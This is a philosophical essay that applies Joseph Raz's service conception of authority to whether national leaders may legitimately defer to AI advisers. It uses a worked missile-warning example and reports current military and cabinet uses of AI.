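# The service conception of authority and when leaders may legitimately defer to AI advisers

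## Authority, advice and the leader with a more reliable adviser

Authority, in political philosophy, is the standing to tell other people what to do in a way that binds them. Courts and governments claim this standing, but philosophers have never agreed on what could give one adult such standing over another. One of the most influential answers is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's service conception of authority. It holds that an authority is legitimate when people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by judging for themselves. Epistemology, the theory of knowledge, has a related debate about when to defer to someone who knows more.

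Both debates bear on a situation that some governments are beginning to face, in which a national leader has an AI adviser whose judgement is more reliable than the leader's own, at least on certain questions. Whether a leader who follows the adviser is giving up authority or exercising it depends partly on what "authority" means, and the word has several meanings.

### Reasons, commands and advice

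A reason for action is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. A collapsed bridge is a reason to take another road, even for a driver who does not know about the collapse. Reasons can conflict (the other road may be much longer), and acting well ordinarily means doing what the balance of reasons supports. A reason for belief is a consideration that counts in favour of thinking something true. A warning sign by the river is a reason to believe that the bridge is down. The driver learns from the sign about an existing reason to avoid the crossing, but the sign does not add a new one.

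The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised 2025) uses this difference to separate two kinds of authority. A doctor's diagnosis gives the patient a reason to believe something, which makes the doctor an epistemic authority (the Encyclopedia's term is "theoretical"). A practical authority issues directives, which are reasons to act. Suppose a legislature sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Drivers already had reason to go at a safe speed, which on an empty road might have been 60. Now they have a duty to keep to 55, and a further duty not to obstruct the police who enforce the limit. The legislature has changed what drivers ought to do simply by following a procedure, much as someone takes on a new duty by making a promise. Philosophers call this ability a normative power.

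Some people use a thinner concept of political authority, on which a state has authority if it may justifiably issue and enforce rules, whether or not anyone has a duty to obey. A thicker concept adds that the state has a right to rule that its subjects owe it a duty to respect. For a leader with an AI adviser, the most important concept is the normative power to impose duties, because the question is whose directives change what people must do.

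The anarchist philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, quoted in the Encyclopedia, observed that obeying someone means doing what they say because they say it. Most theorists call a legitimate command a content-independent reason, meaning that the duty comes from who issued the command and, within limits, would be just as real if the command were different. A manager, for example, may decide what employees do at work, so that an employee's view that another task would be more efficient no longer counts, but still have no power to decide whether they do something dangerous or immoral.

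Advice does not bind the way a command does. Someone who ignores a friend's good advice about a contract may be foolish but has not disobeyed anyone. Advice helps people see reasons that exist independently of it, and if it is mistaken about those reasons, it has no force of its own. The contrast with commands is less clear when the adviser knows far more than the person advised. A patient who takes a pill on a doctor's word usually does not understand the pharmacology, and would have taken a different pill if the doctor had named one. The patient is acting on the source of the advice and hardly at all on its content. Such advice is still not a command, but it begins to guide action in some of the same ways, and this causes much of the difficulty about AI advisers.

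People generally obey a de facto authority, but an authority is legitimate only if it has a right to their obedience. Sociologists, following Max Weber, often call a regime "legitimate" when its people accept it as such, but philosophers would count that as de facto authority only. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, de facto authority also requires that people, or at least the officials, obey because they think the state has the right to rule. So a ministry that always adopts a computer's recommendations has not necessarily accepted the computer as an authority, since its staff may adopt them only because they are short of time.

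### Two relations

A leader with an AI adviser has two relationships, and arguments about the case go wrong when they confuse them.

The leader has, or at least claims, practical authority over the citizens. When the leader orders reservists to report, they acquire a duty to report. The leader's right to give such orders depends on what makes governments legitimate, which is the consent of the governed on one theory and the service the government does them on another.

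The adviser seems to have only epistemic authority over the leader. Its judgement gives the leader a reason to believe something, but no one has to obey it. Yet leaders have a duty to citizens to decide carefully, and if following the system is the most reliable way to decide well, a leader may have a duty to follow it. The system's judgement can then feel like an order, but it need not be one, because the leader would owe that duty to the citizens and not to the system, just as a surgeon who must act on a blood test owes nothing to the laboratory equipment.

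Either relation can also exist without the other. A dictator with no right to rule might own a highly accurate forecasting system, but that accuracy alone would not make the dictator's orders binding. An elected president might have the right to command the army while relying on a system that is worse than guessing.

Some philosophers would deny that the relations differ in kind. The Encyclopedia cites Heidi Hurd, who holds that practical authority is incoherent and that governments are at best theoretical authorities about duties people already have. If she is right, a government and an AI system have the same kind of authority, and a system that knew more about people's duties than the government did would have the better claim to be heard. The Encyclopedia sets this view aside, as most of the literature does. Still, the distinction between knowing best and being entitled to decide is a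 philosophical thesis that needs to be defended.

A leader who follows the adviser still gives the order that moves the troops, so the power to bind citizens appears to remain with the leader. Those who see this deference as abdication reply that the office entrusts judgement to a particular person, and that citizens were promised more than that person's signature under someone else's judgement. Those who see it as a proper use of authority answer that leaders have always relied on intelligence chiefs and economists, and that choosing the better source is a large part of the job.

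### The missile example

Suppose that, during a crisis, satellites show a rival state moving missiles out of their garrisons. The leader must judge whether the movement is an exercise or preparation for an attack. On comparable past calls, the AI adviser was right 90% of the time and the leader 70%. This time the adviser judges that it is an exercise, and the leader thinks it is preparation for an attack. These figures are invented, and no real system has a published record of this kind.

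A little arithmetic shows what they imply. Suppose that exercises and attacks were equally common among the past calls, that adviser and leader were each as good at recognising one as the other, and that their mistakes were independent. Then in 100 such cases:

| | Leader right | Leader wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser right | 63 | 27 |
| Adviser wrong | 7 | 3 |

They disagree in 34 cases, and the adviser is right in 27 of them. The leader's dissent is some evidence against the adviser's view, so learning of the disagreement lowers the probability that the adviser is right from 90% to about 79%. That is still far too high to favour "attack".

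The result depends little on the assumption that the leader's and adviser's errors are independent, which is a strong one because a single clever deception could fool both. If the leader is wrong every time the adviser is, they disagree in 20 cases and the adviser is right in all of them. If the adviser's ten mistakes all fall where the leader is right, they disagree in 40 cases and the adviser is right in 30. However the errors overlap, the adviser is right in at least three-quarters of the disagreements.

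The assumption about exercises and attacks matters more. If nine in ten past movements had been exercises, a program that printed "exercise" every time would also be 90% accurate, but it would miss every attack. The example has to stipulate the assumption because an accuracy figure alone can't rule out such a program.

Even with everything stipulated, the adviser has answered only a question of fact. A leader who accepts the 79% still faces roughly a one-in-five chance of attack and must decide whether to raise the alert. Doing nothing could leave the country's forces exposed, while mobilising could frighten the rival into war. How to weigh those risks is a separate question, and the adviser's good record on missile movements is no evidence that it can answer that question well.

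### AI advice in government and war

No government is known to have let an AI system make a decision like this one. But parts of the situation already exist, most visibly in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces there rely on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and helps identify targets. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible without it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that the system brought information to senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it used to take.

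Officially, the AI's targeting proposals are advice. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands the American forces in the region, said in March that "Humans will always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when, in a video covered by DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. But it is unclear how much time those humans have to decide. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official interviewed in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), said that operators have very little time to review each proposed target, and that it becomes harder to ensure control over what gets hit. On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and an over-reliance on AI. As of late November the Pentagon had not released its findings,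 so how much the AI contributed remains unsettled.

Automation bias is following a machine more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The case counts against the view that it is obviously safer for the human to overrule the machine.

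Targeting is quite different from a national leader's judgement about war and peace. Feldstein's larger complaint is that the systems generate targets efficiently but do not address whether more strikes bring victory, a question leaders then answered badly by themselves.

Political leaders use AI more informally, and outsiders know less about it. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day structuring his thoughts with chatbots, asking for more ideas over four or five rounds. But when AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom of information request, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* also reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz tried an AI tool on a pension bill and found its output astonishing, "even down to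 specific wording". In Britain, the released prompts of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, were more mundane. There were seven questions, including which podcasts to appear on. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) describes AI summarising British ministers' briefings, and the Treasury also used AI in its 2025 spending review.

None of these chatbots has a record close to that of the adviser in the missile example. AlgorithmWatch ran small tests with the kind of prompt an official might write, and found that changing which politician the answer was for sometimes reversed the chatbot's answer about which policy the evidence favoured. The tests were too small to show how often this happens, but a minister who got such an answer would have little way of knowing that it depended on who it was for.

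The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in giving an AI adviser a formal role. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet, and of the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, from January 2026. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*, the system would analyse decisions in real time and give technical advice.

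It is unclear whether the system took its seat on schedule. An undated official page, the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System*, describes it in the present tense as an advisory member of federal, ministerial and company boards, which suggests that it has started but does not show when. On September 2, 2026, the cabinet approved the launch of a "Cabinet AI Advisor", according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. It consists of 32 specialised AI advisers that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of proposals and make recommendations. The government has not explained whether this is the system it promised in 2025, a part of it or a replacement. Two weeks later, the executive council of Abu Dhabi, which governs that emirate and not the federation, held its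 first meeting with its own AI platform, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026).

At the September 2 meeting, the federal cabinet also approved a system for issuing cabinet decisions with the AI adviser's support, so that work continues and decisions come quickly. The official statement places this within "a governed framework" but does not specify which minister, if any, must agree before a decision goes out.

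## How Raz's service conception works

Raz developed much of the service conception in reply to philosophical anarchism, the view that no government has a right to obedience. Wolff (1970) made the anarchist case in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, arguing that obeying anyone conflicts with the duty to act on one's own judgement. This argument applies well beyond governments, because a patient who trusts a doctor, or a leader who trusts a human or AI adviser, also replaces their own judgement with another's.

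### Wolff's challenge

Wolff assumes that adults are responsible for what they do. He thinks that because they can reason about their choices, they have a continuing and demanding duty to take responsibility for them. They have to find out the facts, predict what will happen, examine their motives and principles, and make the final decision themselves. He calls this autonomy. Autonomous people can take advice, but only by working out for themselves whether it is good. They learn about their moral obligations as one mathematician learns from another, by following the proof, rather than as people learn from an explorer, by believing reports of places they have never seen.

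Authority, by contrast, requires people to do as they are told because of who is telling them. Wolff imagines a passenger on a sinking ship whose captain is giving orders about the lifeboats. The passenger may well do what the captain says, since everyone else is doing so and confusion would be dangerous. But he would do the same if another passenger had started shouting orders and people had followed. He is therefore complying for his own reasons and has not accepted that the captain has any right to command. Wolff thinks that an autonomous person can comply with the law only in this way. If everyone has a duty to be autonomous, no state can have subjects who are bound to obey it, and the idea of a legitimate state is empty.

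Wolff thinks it is sometimes reasonable to hand over one's judgement, as when someone gives up autonomy over their health by committing to whatever treatment a doctor prescribes. He even wonders whether it is ever reasonable to do otherwise in a world of technical expertise, which is an awkward concession from someone who considers autonomy our primary obligation. But he insists that people who give up their autonomy stay responsible for what they then do, so a leader could not pass the blame for a war to an adviser.

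### Reasons for setting reasons aside

Raz's answer depends on a distinction between first-order and second-order reasons, which Perry (1989) sets out in *Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty and Legal Theory* before criticising it. First-order reasons come directly from people's interests, desires or moral concerns, as when rain is a reason to carry an umbrella. A second-order reason is a reason to act, or not to act, on some other reason. The kind that matters for authority is the exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons.

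One of Raz's examples is Ann, who has until midnight to accept a complicated investment. After a long and upsetting day, she does not trust herself to assess it, so she turns it down, though she does not think it is a bad investment. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on whatever she might conclude about the investment that night, but it does not make the investment any worse.

Another example is Jeremy, a soldier whose commanding officer orders him to take a tradesman's van. A friend gives him weighty reasons to refuse. Jeremy grants that the friend may be right, but thinks the order means that the decision is not his to make. If he is right, a slightly better argument from the friend would change nothing, because the order is an exclusionary reason, which defeats the reasons it covers whatever their weight. The scope of an exclusionary reason therefore matters a great deal, since it has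 no effect on reasons it does not cover.

For Raz, exclusion restricts which reasons people act on, but they may still think about the excluded ones. Moore (2023), in *Requiem for a Concept*, points out that "excluding" a reason could mean not being moved by it, not having to count it when working out what is right, or not thinking about it at all. Raz consistently meant the first. He saw nothing wrong with people going through the excluded arguments as an exercise, provided they did not trust the result enough to act on it. A leader with good reason to act on an adviser's verdict could therefore still order a briefing on the opposite case.

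On this analysis, a binding order is both a first-order reason to do the thing ordered and an exclusionary reason not to act on certain reasons against doing it. Raz thinks that duties in general have this structure.

This already gives Raz the outline of a reply to the anarchist. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, quotes a principle from Raz's early work that Wolff might have written. According to this principle, reason never justifies giving up the right and duty to act on one's own judgement of what ought to be done, all things considered. But "all things" includes second-order reasons. Patients who follow the doctor's verdict because they judge it a better guide than their own opinion are acting on their own judgement of the whole situation, including the limits of their competence. On this view, Wolff wrongly assumed that autonomous people must decide every question on its merits.

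The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a blunter reply, which denies that people have any such duty of autonomy. On this view, their actions need only reliably match the reasons that apply to them, and this can happen through an authority that understands those reasons even if they do not. A leader would then not need to have judged that the adviser deserves to be followed, as the first reply requires, as long as following it works.

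### The arbitrator

The account so far explains what it means for a directive to bind, but not what the directive should be based on. Raz gives the example of two people who agree to let an arbitrator settle their dispute. Suppose Ana and Ben are closing a business they owned together. Ana did most of the work, Ben put up most of the money, and the arbitrator awards Ana 60% of what is left.

The arbitrator ought to base the award on the work, the money and whatever else already bore on how Ana and Ben should divide the business. An arbitrator who decided by tossing a coin, or by which of them was more charming, would be abusing the role. Raz generalises this into the dependence thesis, which holds that an authoritative directive should be based on reasons that already apply to its subjects, independently of the directive, and that bear on what they should do in the circumstances it covers.

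Under the thesis, an award can be binding even if the arbitrator weighs those reasons incorrectly. If only correct awards were binding, Ana and Ben would have to settle their dispute again to find out whether the arbitrator had settled it. The thesis also allows authorities to require things people did not already have to do. Before there is any tax law, citizens have a reason to pay a fair share towards common needs, but no reason to pay an exact sum by an exact date. A tax law can serve that reason by setting the sum and the date.

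Now suppose Ben accepts that the award is a reason to hand over 60%, but says the money he put in is a reason to hand over less. The arbitrator has already taken that money into account, so Ben would count it twice if he weighed it against the award. Raz concludes that people may count either the directive or the reasons behind it, but not both. This is the main support for his preemption thesis, that an authority's directive replaces some of the reasons its subjects would otherwise have acted on, rather than simply being added to them.

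The double-counting argument applies only to considerations that the award reflects, and this limit matters for advisers. If the arbitrator never learned that Ben had paid off one of Ana's debts, Ben would not be counting the debt twice by bringing it up. There may still be good reason not to let him reopen the matter, since the parties wanted an end to the dispute and each is likely to believe they have found overlooked facts in their own favour. But that argument is about how badly people judge their own disputes, and it needs evidence about the people and the disputes.

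The dependence thesis concerns how an authority should reach its decisions, and the preemption thesis describes how a legitimate authority's directives affect its subjects' reasons. Neither explains how anyone comes to have authority. Ana and Ben's arbitrator could cite their agreement as a basis for authority, but most governments have no such agreement and need some other claim to legitimacy.

### What makes an authority legitimate

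For Raz, that claim usually comes from the normal justification thesis. Under this thesis, person A normally has authority over person B if B is likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to B by accepting A's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

The thesis compares the authority with the subject rather than with an ideal, so a mediocre authority can pass if the subject would do worse alone. What matters is how well the subject would do by trying to follow the directives, which depends on more than the authority's knowledge. An adviser who is nearly always right would fail if the leader nearly always misread its reports. The subject's reasons also need not be selfish. A soldier's reasons include the safety of other people, and a leader's include the interests of the whole country.

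Consent plays only a small part in Raz's account. Kirby explains that, for Raz, consent to an authority or respect for it can make the authority legitimate only in marginal cases, where it would otherwise fall just short.

The normal justification thesis is not enough by itself, because on some matters it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of government psychologists who could direct a man to better friendships than he would choose. Their directives would satisfy the thesis, but it would still be better for him to choose his own friends. Raz therefore adds the independence condition, which limits authority to matters where acting rightly is more important than deciding for oneself. The condition protects the value of people partly creating their own lives through the projects and relationships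 they choose. It is much less obvious that a head of government's choices on behalf of millions of other people can have that kind of value.

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz added the knowability condition, which requires that subjects be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. They must be able to learn this through an inquiry proportionate to the importance of the matter. Raz's reason is that people benefit from an authority by following its directives, and except in special circumstances, they can do so reliably only if they have reliable beliefs about who has authority and what the directives are.

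It is unclear whether people must also believe that the authority is legitimate. Kirby reads the 2006 article as requiring this belief, and thinks the requirement fits Raz's claim that people who follow an authority are still relying on themselves. But Raz also defended perfectionist government, meaning government that promotes a true view of the good life, even over citizens who reject that view. Kirby argues that this defence works only if an authority can be legitimate without people believing that it is, and concludes that Raz has to choose between the defence and the belief requirement. Placani (2021) doubts that real subjects can satisfy the knowability condition.

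The conditions of legitimacy are the normal justification thesis, the independence condition and the knowability condition. Kirby also counts the dependence thesis as a condition, because an authority that does not try to weigh its subjects' reasons is not serving them. But Raz says that directives *should* be based on those reasons, which reads more like a standard for authorities to meet. An arbitrator who breaches this standard once has made a bad award, but it would be strange to conclude that none of their later awards could bind anyone.

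### Authority in pieces

Because these tests compare one authority with one subject on one matter, their results usually differ from person to person. A medicines regulator may have authority over most people, who cannot test a drug, and less over a pharmacologist who understands that drug better than the regulator's staff do. A government that regulates medicines well may have no authority over how people bring up their children. Raz thought that states nevertheless claim authority over all their subjects on any matter they choose to regulate, and he doubted that any state has authority that broad.

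A single mistaken directive does not end an authority's legitimacy. The normal justification thesis compares following the authority with acting on one's own judgment over a range of cases, and the better way can still go wrong in some of them. A subject who could reliably pick out the mistaken directives in advance would do better to ignore just those, but such a subject would hardly need the authority.

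An authority may pass the test because it knows more than its subjects, is less biased, or is less likely to give in to temptation. It may also save them the time and effort of working everything out, which can be worthwhile even when they would have reached the same answer. Finally, it can solve problems that no individual could solve, however wise, because the solution depends on many people acting together. For example, drivers need to keep to the same side of the road, but it does not much matter which. Raz thought that this ability to coordinate people was a major factor in the legitimacy of political authorities, and perhaps the main one.

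An adviser can supply most of these services. A good one offers expertise and saves time, and it may be free of some of the leader's biases, though it can have others of its own. It can also tell the leader when coordination is needed. But it cannot coordinate a country by advising a leader confidentially, because people coordinate around directives they can all see and expect one another to follow. Reservists report to the right bases on the right day because the leader has ordered them to. If an adviser's verdicts were published and every ministry acted on them without waiting for the leader, the adviser might start to coordinate people too, but it would then be doing much more than advising.

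### Whether exclusion does any work

Raz's account relies on exclusionary reasons, and some philosophers doubt that anyone needs them. Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that Raz's examples show only that such reasoning is coherent, and that ordinary weighing explains each example at least as well. Considering an offer is itself an act, and Ann's tiredness is a first-order reason against doing it that evening. Jeremy's order can be a very heavy first-order reason, outweighed only by something like a gross injustice. This fits military practice, since even American military law does not require soldiers to obey every order. Himma adds that people reasoned well before Raz invented the concept, and that Raz introduced his account of rules as a proposal. On his view, an extra level of reasons complicates deliberation for no obvious gain.

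Himma lists Perry among the critics who think that exclusionary reasons are first-order reasons that outweigh the others, but Perry's position in the 1989 article is milder. He accepts that excluding reasons can be a rational strategy for people who are uncertain what they ought to do, but argues that other second-order reasons let them deal with their uncertainty while still taking the underlying considerations into account. He finds these mainly in institutions, especially in the way common-law judges treat earlier decisions.

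Raz died in 2022, before Himma's article came out, so his side of the argument has to come from earlier work. Part of it is in a passage Himma quotes, where Raz writes that a rule "merely relays the force of the reasons" on which it is based. Suppose Jeremy treats the order as a heavy reason and adds it to the considerations his commander has already weighed. If the order's weight comes from those considerations, he is counting them twice. He could avoid this by counting the order and leaving out the considerations behind it, but then the weighing model gets the right answer by excluding reasons, as Raz recommends.

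Raz also takes people's reactions as a sign that they assess actions at two levels. Suppose a soldier disobeys an order and turns out to have been right on the merits. His superior officer will be torn, thinking both that the soldier did the right thing and that he was wrong to disregard the order. This is fairly weak evidence, since the officer could simply be blaming the soldier for taking a risk that happened to turn out well.

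The more important reply concerns people who weigh reasons badly. Critics have long objected that it cannot be rational to ignore the facts of a particular case, and that checking each case for exceptions brings back the deliberation that authority was meant to end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz answers that people should depart from a rule or directive only in clear cases and should not look for less obvious ones. He compared this to adding up a long column of figures. If the figures are all whole numbers, a total that includes a fraction is obviously wrong, but a total that is off by thousands may look right until someone redoes the sum. People can correct clear mistakes without redoing the authority's work, but to find the others they would have to rely on the same poor judgement that led them to turn to the authority.

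The dispute seems to me to depend on this point. Someone who always gave an order or a verdict exactly the weight it deserved would gain nothing from exclusion, and Himma is right about such a person. But Ann cannot trust her weighing that night, so telling her to weigh more carefully doesn't help. Perry's point survives this reply, though. People can give their own view any weight between none and full, and the right weight in a given field depends on how reliable their corrections are there.

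In *In defense of exclusionary reasons*, Adams defends exclusion but rejects Raz's account of it as a restriction on motives, mainly because people cannot choose which of their reasons will move them. He compares exclusion to the rule in American criminal trials against using evidence the police obtained illegally. An illegally obtained confession may be perfectly reliable, but the court disqualifies it because of the kind of decision a trial is supposed to be. Similarly, a leader deciding whether to raise a military alert should disregard its effect on the next election, even if the leader could weigh that effect very accurately. If Adams is right, exclusion can be useful even when people weigh reasons well.

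### The missile example under each condition

In the missile example, the adviser and the leader disagree about whether an attack is coming. The example stipulates that the adviser classifies missile movements correctly 90% of the time and the leader 70%. This does not by itself satisfy the normal justification thesis, which is about how well people act.

On the assumptions made earlier, 100 past calls would include 50 attacks and 50 exercises. A leader who raised the alert exactly when the adviser reported an attack would have missed five attacks and raised five false alarms. If the leader had followed their own judgement instead, they would have missed 15 attacks and raised 15 false alarms, so following the adviser is better however bad each kind of error is. Raising the alert at every movement would have missed no attacks but caused 50 false alarms. This third policy would be the best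 if a missed attack were more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, which the adviser's record cannot establish. The thesis is therefore met for the question "Is this an exercise?", but whether it is met for "Should we raise the alert?" remains open.

The example does not show whether the adviser satisfies the dependence thesis either, because it specifies how often the adviser is right but not what its verdicts are based on. A verdict based on fuel deliveries and radio traffic would reflect facts that bear on the leader's decision. It is also unclear whether a machine can try to weigh a leader's reasons, in the sense Kirby thinks an authority must, or can only produce outputs that match them.

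The independence condition is probably met for the factual question. Few people would think it important that a head of government interpret satellite pictures personally, and leaders already leave this to analysts. Whether the condition is met for the decision to risk a war is very much an open question.

Knowability is the easiest condition to overlook in the example, because the example stipulates that the leader knows the adviser's record. A real leader would have to find out, perhaps in a few hours, whether the record was genuine and whether the present crisis was comparable to the past cases.

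For preemption, it matters that the adviser gives advice rather than orders. Raz once held that an expert's advice, such as a stock-market tip from a knowledgeable friend, gives an exclusionary reason. Moore reports that Raz apparently changed his mind in 2010, and finds the earlier view puzzling because advice changes what people should believe but not their reasons for action. If the adviser's verdict preempts anything, it is most plausibly the leader's own opinion about the missiles. Even this affects the odds, since the chance of an attack is 10% if the leader's suspicion counts for nothing and about 21% if it counts as evidence. The double-counting argument does not justify preempting more than that opinion, because the adviser never weighed the danger of provoking a war against the danger of being caught unprepared. A leader who weighs them is therefore not counting anything twice.

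## The view that following a better adviser is a proper use of authority

A leader who accepts an AI adviser's judgment about a missile movement has still decided whose judgment to accept. The argument that such a leader is exercising authority rather than giving it up starts from that decision.

### Choosing one's own guide

In his 2006 article, Raz compared following an authority with taking advice and with using a technical device. He thought people keep their "ultimate self-reliance" in all three, because they use their own judgement to decide what to follow. A hiker in fog may feel sure that north lies somewhere else but still trust her compass, because she knows how much people struggle to walk straight in fog. She would stop trusting it if she noticed a large magnet in her pack.

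In a passage that Kirby quotes, Raz says that people value the ability to use their own judgement for its purpose, which is to get them to act as their reasons require. On this view, people use that ability well when they use it to find a better guide, but not when they insist on working everything out alone and get it wrong.

On Kirby's reading of Raz, the defence covers only people who follow a guide because they see a reason to trust it. He points out that people who do what they have reason to do because they fear punishment, or because someone has manipulated them, are hardly relying on themselves. A leader who follows the adviser only because the staff always do, or because overruling it would look bad at an inquiry, might make the same decisions as one who has studied its record, but could not claim the same self-reliance.

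### From the leader to the citizens

Citizens are concerned with whether a leader's orders fit the reasons that apply to them, rather than with whether the leader is self-reliant. In the missile example, a reservist has a strong reason to report for duty if an attack is coming and to stay at work otherwise. On the figures given earlier, a leader who followed the adviser would be wrong about the attack a third as often as one who did not. The reservists cannot interpret the satellite pictures themselves, so they depend on the leader to use the adviser that interprets them best.

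This suggests an argument at two levels, in which the adviser serves the leader so that the leader can serve the citizens. Three of its premises are Raz's:

1. A government has legitimate authority over citizens on a matter if they would act better on their own reasons by following its directives than by judging for themselves.
2. Its directives should rest on the reasons that already apply to those citizens.
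3. People who follow a guide because they have judged it better than themselves are still relying on their own judgement.

The others extend his account to an office-holder with an adviser:

4. On some matters, the leader's directives would fit the citizens' reasons better if the leader followed the adviser.
5. The leader can find out which matters these are.
6. On at least some of them, it is more important to the citizens that the leader decide well than that the leader decide personally.
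7. Leaders ought to use their authority to serve citizens as well as they reasonably can.

Two conclusions are supposed to follow:

8. On those matters, a leader who follows the adviser is using authority for the purpose that justifies it, and ought to do so.
9. A leader who refuses serves the citizens worse, and this can weaken the leader's legitimacy.

The duty to defer depends heavily on the premise that leaders ought to serve citizens as well as they reasonably can. That premise does not follow from Raz's test of legitimacy, which even a mediocre government can pass. A leader who is right 70% of the time easily passes when the reservists can only guess. Such a leader could ignore the adviser for years, greatly harming everyone, and still have legitimate authority.

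A leader who refused would lose that authority in a narrower range of cases, such as when the leader was only slightly better than the citizens to begin with, or when the citizens could consult the adviser themselves. Suppose a government publishes the forecasts of a reliable epidemic model, and the health minister overrules them on a hunch and tells parents that schools are safe. Parents would do better to believe the forecasts, so the minister would lose authority over them on that question, but might keep authority over when schools open, since that takes coordination. If the forecasts had stayed secret, the parents would have had nothing better than the minister to follow. It would be odd if a minister could protect their legitimacy by hiding the better source, so Raz's test probably does not capture everything that is wrong with ignoring a better source.

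The argument also depends on which theory of legitimacy one accepts. An article in Politika contrasts "will-based" theories with "belief-based" ones, which tie legitimacy to how well political decisions respond to superior knowledge of what the right decision is. It cites Raz's service conception as a prime example of a belief-based theory. Raz held that even democracy's legitimacy depends on its ability to deliver sound decisions. Anyone who thinks that legitimacy comes only from the will of the citizens will reject the argument's first premise.

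In a 2023 book, the philosopher Fabienne Peter defends a position in between. She argues that legitimacy depends both on respect for the citizens' will and on how decision-making responds to evidence of what there is most reason to do. A theory of this kind strengthens the claim about refusal, because a leader who dismissed strong evidence would lose some legitimacy even if the citizens could not have done any better.

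Peter's lecture *Political deference* comes closest to the conclusion. Most political philosophers accept that people may have to defer to others on empirical matters, but not that citizens must ever defer to someone else's political judgement. Peter argues that citizens and political leaders are sometimes rationally and morally required to do so. That would allow a leader to defer on whether to raise the alert as well as on what the missiles are doing. The two-level argument does not need to go that far, and it is safer if it covers only deference on the question on which the adviser has a record.

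### Who has to do the weighing

One objection draws on Raz's dependence thesis. Raz's wording does not specify who must consider the subjects' reasons, but Kirby takes the thesis to require that a command come from the authority's "own attempt to assess and weigh" them. A president who signs whatever a system recommends has made no such attempt.

An example from David Owens's *What Is the Problem with Authority?* shows why it might matter whether leaders try to weigh the reasons for their orders themselves. An officer orders a soldier to confiscate a car. The soldier is not supposed to consider the inconvenience to the owner, or the harm to relations between the army and the public, because the officer should have considered them before giving the order. But suppose the officer copied the registration number from a list made by a program that chose cars by size and distance. Then the soldier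 has relied on the officer to consider the owner, and the officer has relied on the program, which did not take the owner into account.

Defenders of this view can reply that an authority is often an office or institution, which can weigh reasons through many people. Few legislators study every clause of a tax law before voting for it. They rely on committees and officials' estimates, and citizens do not usually think this frees them from paying the tax. If the dependence thesis required whoever issues a directive to weigh every reason personally, hardly any modern government would satisfy it.

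Ana and Ben would not mind if the arbitrator who divided their business had hired an accountant to value the stock, but they would mind if the arbitrator had passed the whole file to a cleverer colleague and signed the colleague's decision. The colleague might have weighed everything relevant, in which case the award would rest on the right reasons. Ana and Ben's complaint would be that they picked this arbitrator and somebody else decided. That may be a good complaint, and citizens may have a similar one against an elected leader who defers to an adviser, but it concerns who was entrusted with the decision, not what the decision was based on.

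So the office may weigh reasons through its advisers, provided that someone in it weighs each reason that matters. The leader must personally weigh any that the advisers leave out. In the car example, the officer need not recalculate the distances, but must know that the program ignores the owners, and must consider them. In the missile example, the leader still has to weigh the risks of raising the alert against those of not raising it.

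Adding more advisers does not remove the task. Each of the 32 specialised advisers in the United Arab Emirates' cabinet system could do its part perfectly while nobody decided how much environmental damage a given economic gain was worth. A leader could ask the system what it leaves out, and would often get a useful answer. But a leader with no other way to find out would be relying on the adviser to determine how far it should be trusted, which comes close to giving up the judgement that was supposed to preserve self-reliance.

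### Why authority does not pass to the adviser

If a government has authority because it helps citizens act on their reasons, and that help is good only because of the adviser, the adviser might seem to have the better claim to rule. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, finds a similar implication in an argument for single-issue legislatures, which would each handle one area of policy. He holds that if the argument succeeded, it could also be extended to support decision-making by advanced AI. People who defend deference to an adviser need to explain why their own argument does not lead to replacing the leader.

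Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, notes that Raz's normal justification thesis could be about when it makes sense to accept another person's guidance, or about when that person has a right to rule. Accepting guidance can make sense even when the adviser has no such right. A patient, for example, may have excellent grounds for treating a doctor's word as final, but this gives the doctor no right to rule the patient and does not by itself give the patient a moral duty to comply.

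He then imagines someone who is infallible about morality and always directs people to do exactly what it requires. People ought to do everything this person directs, but only because they already ought to do it. Someone who steals after being told not to does wrong by stealing, but does no further wrong by disobeying. On this argument, even perfect accuracy does not create a duty to obey, so there is no duty to obey an adviser just because it is right 90% of the time.

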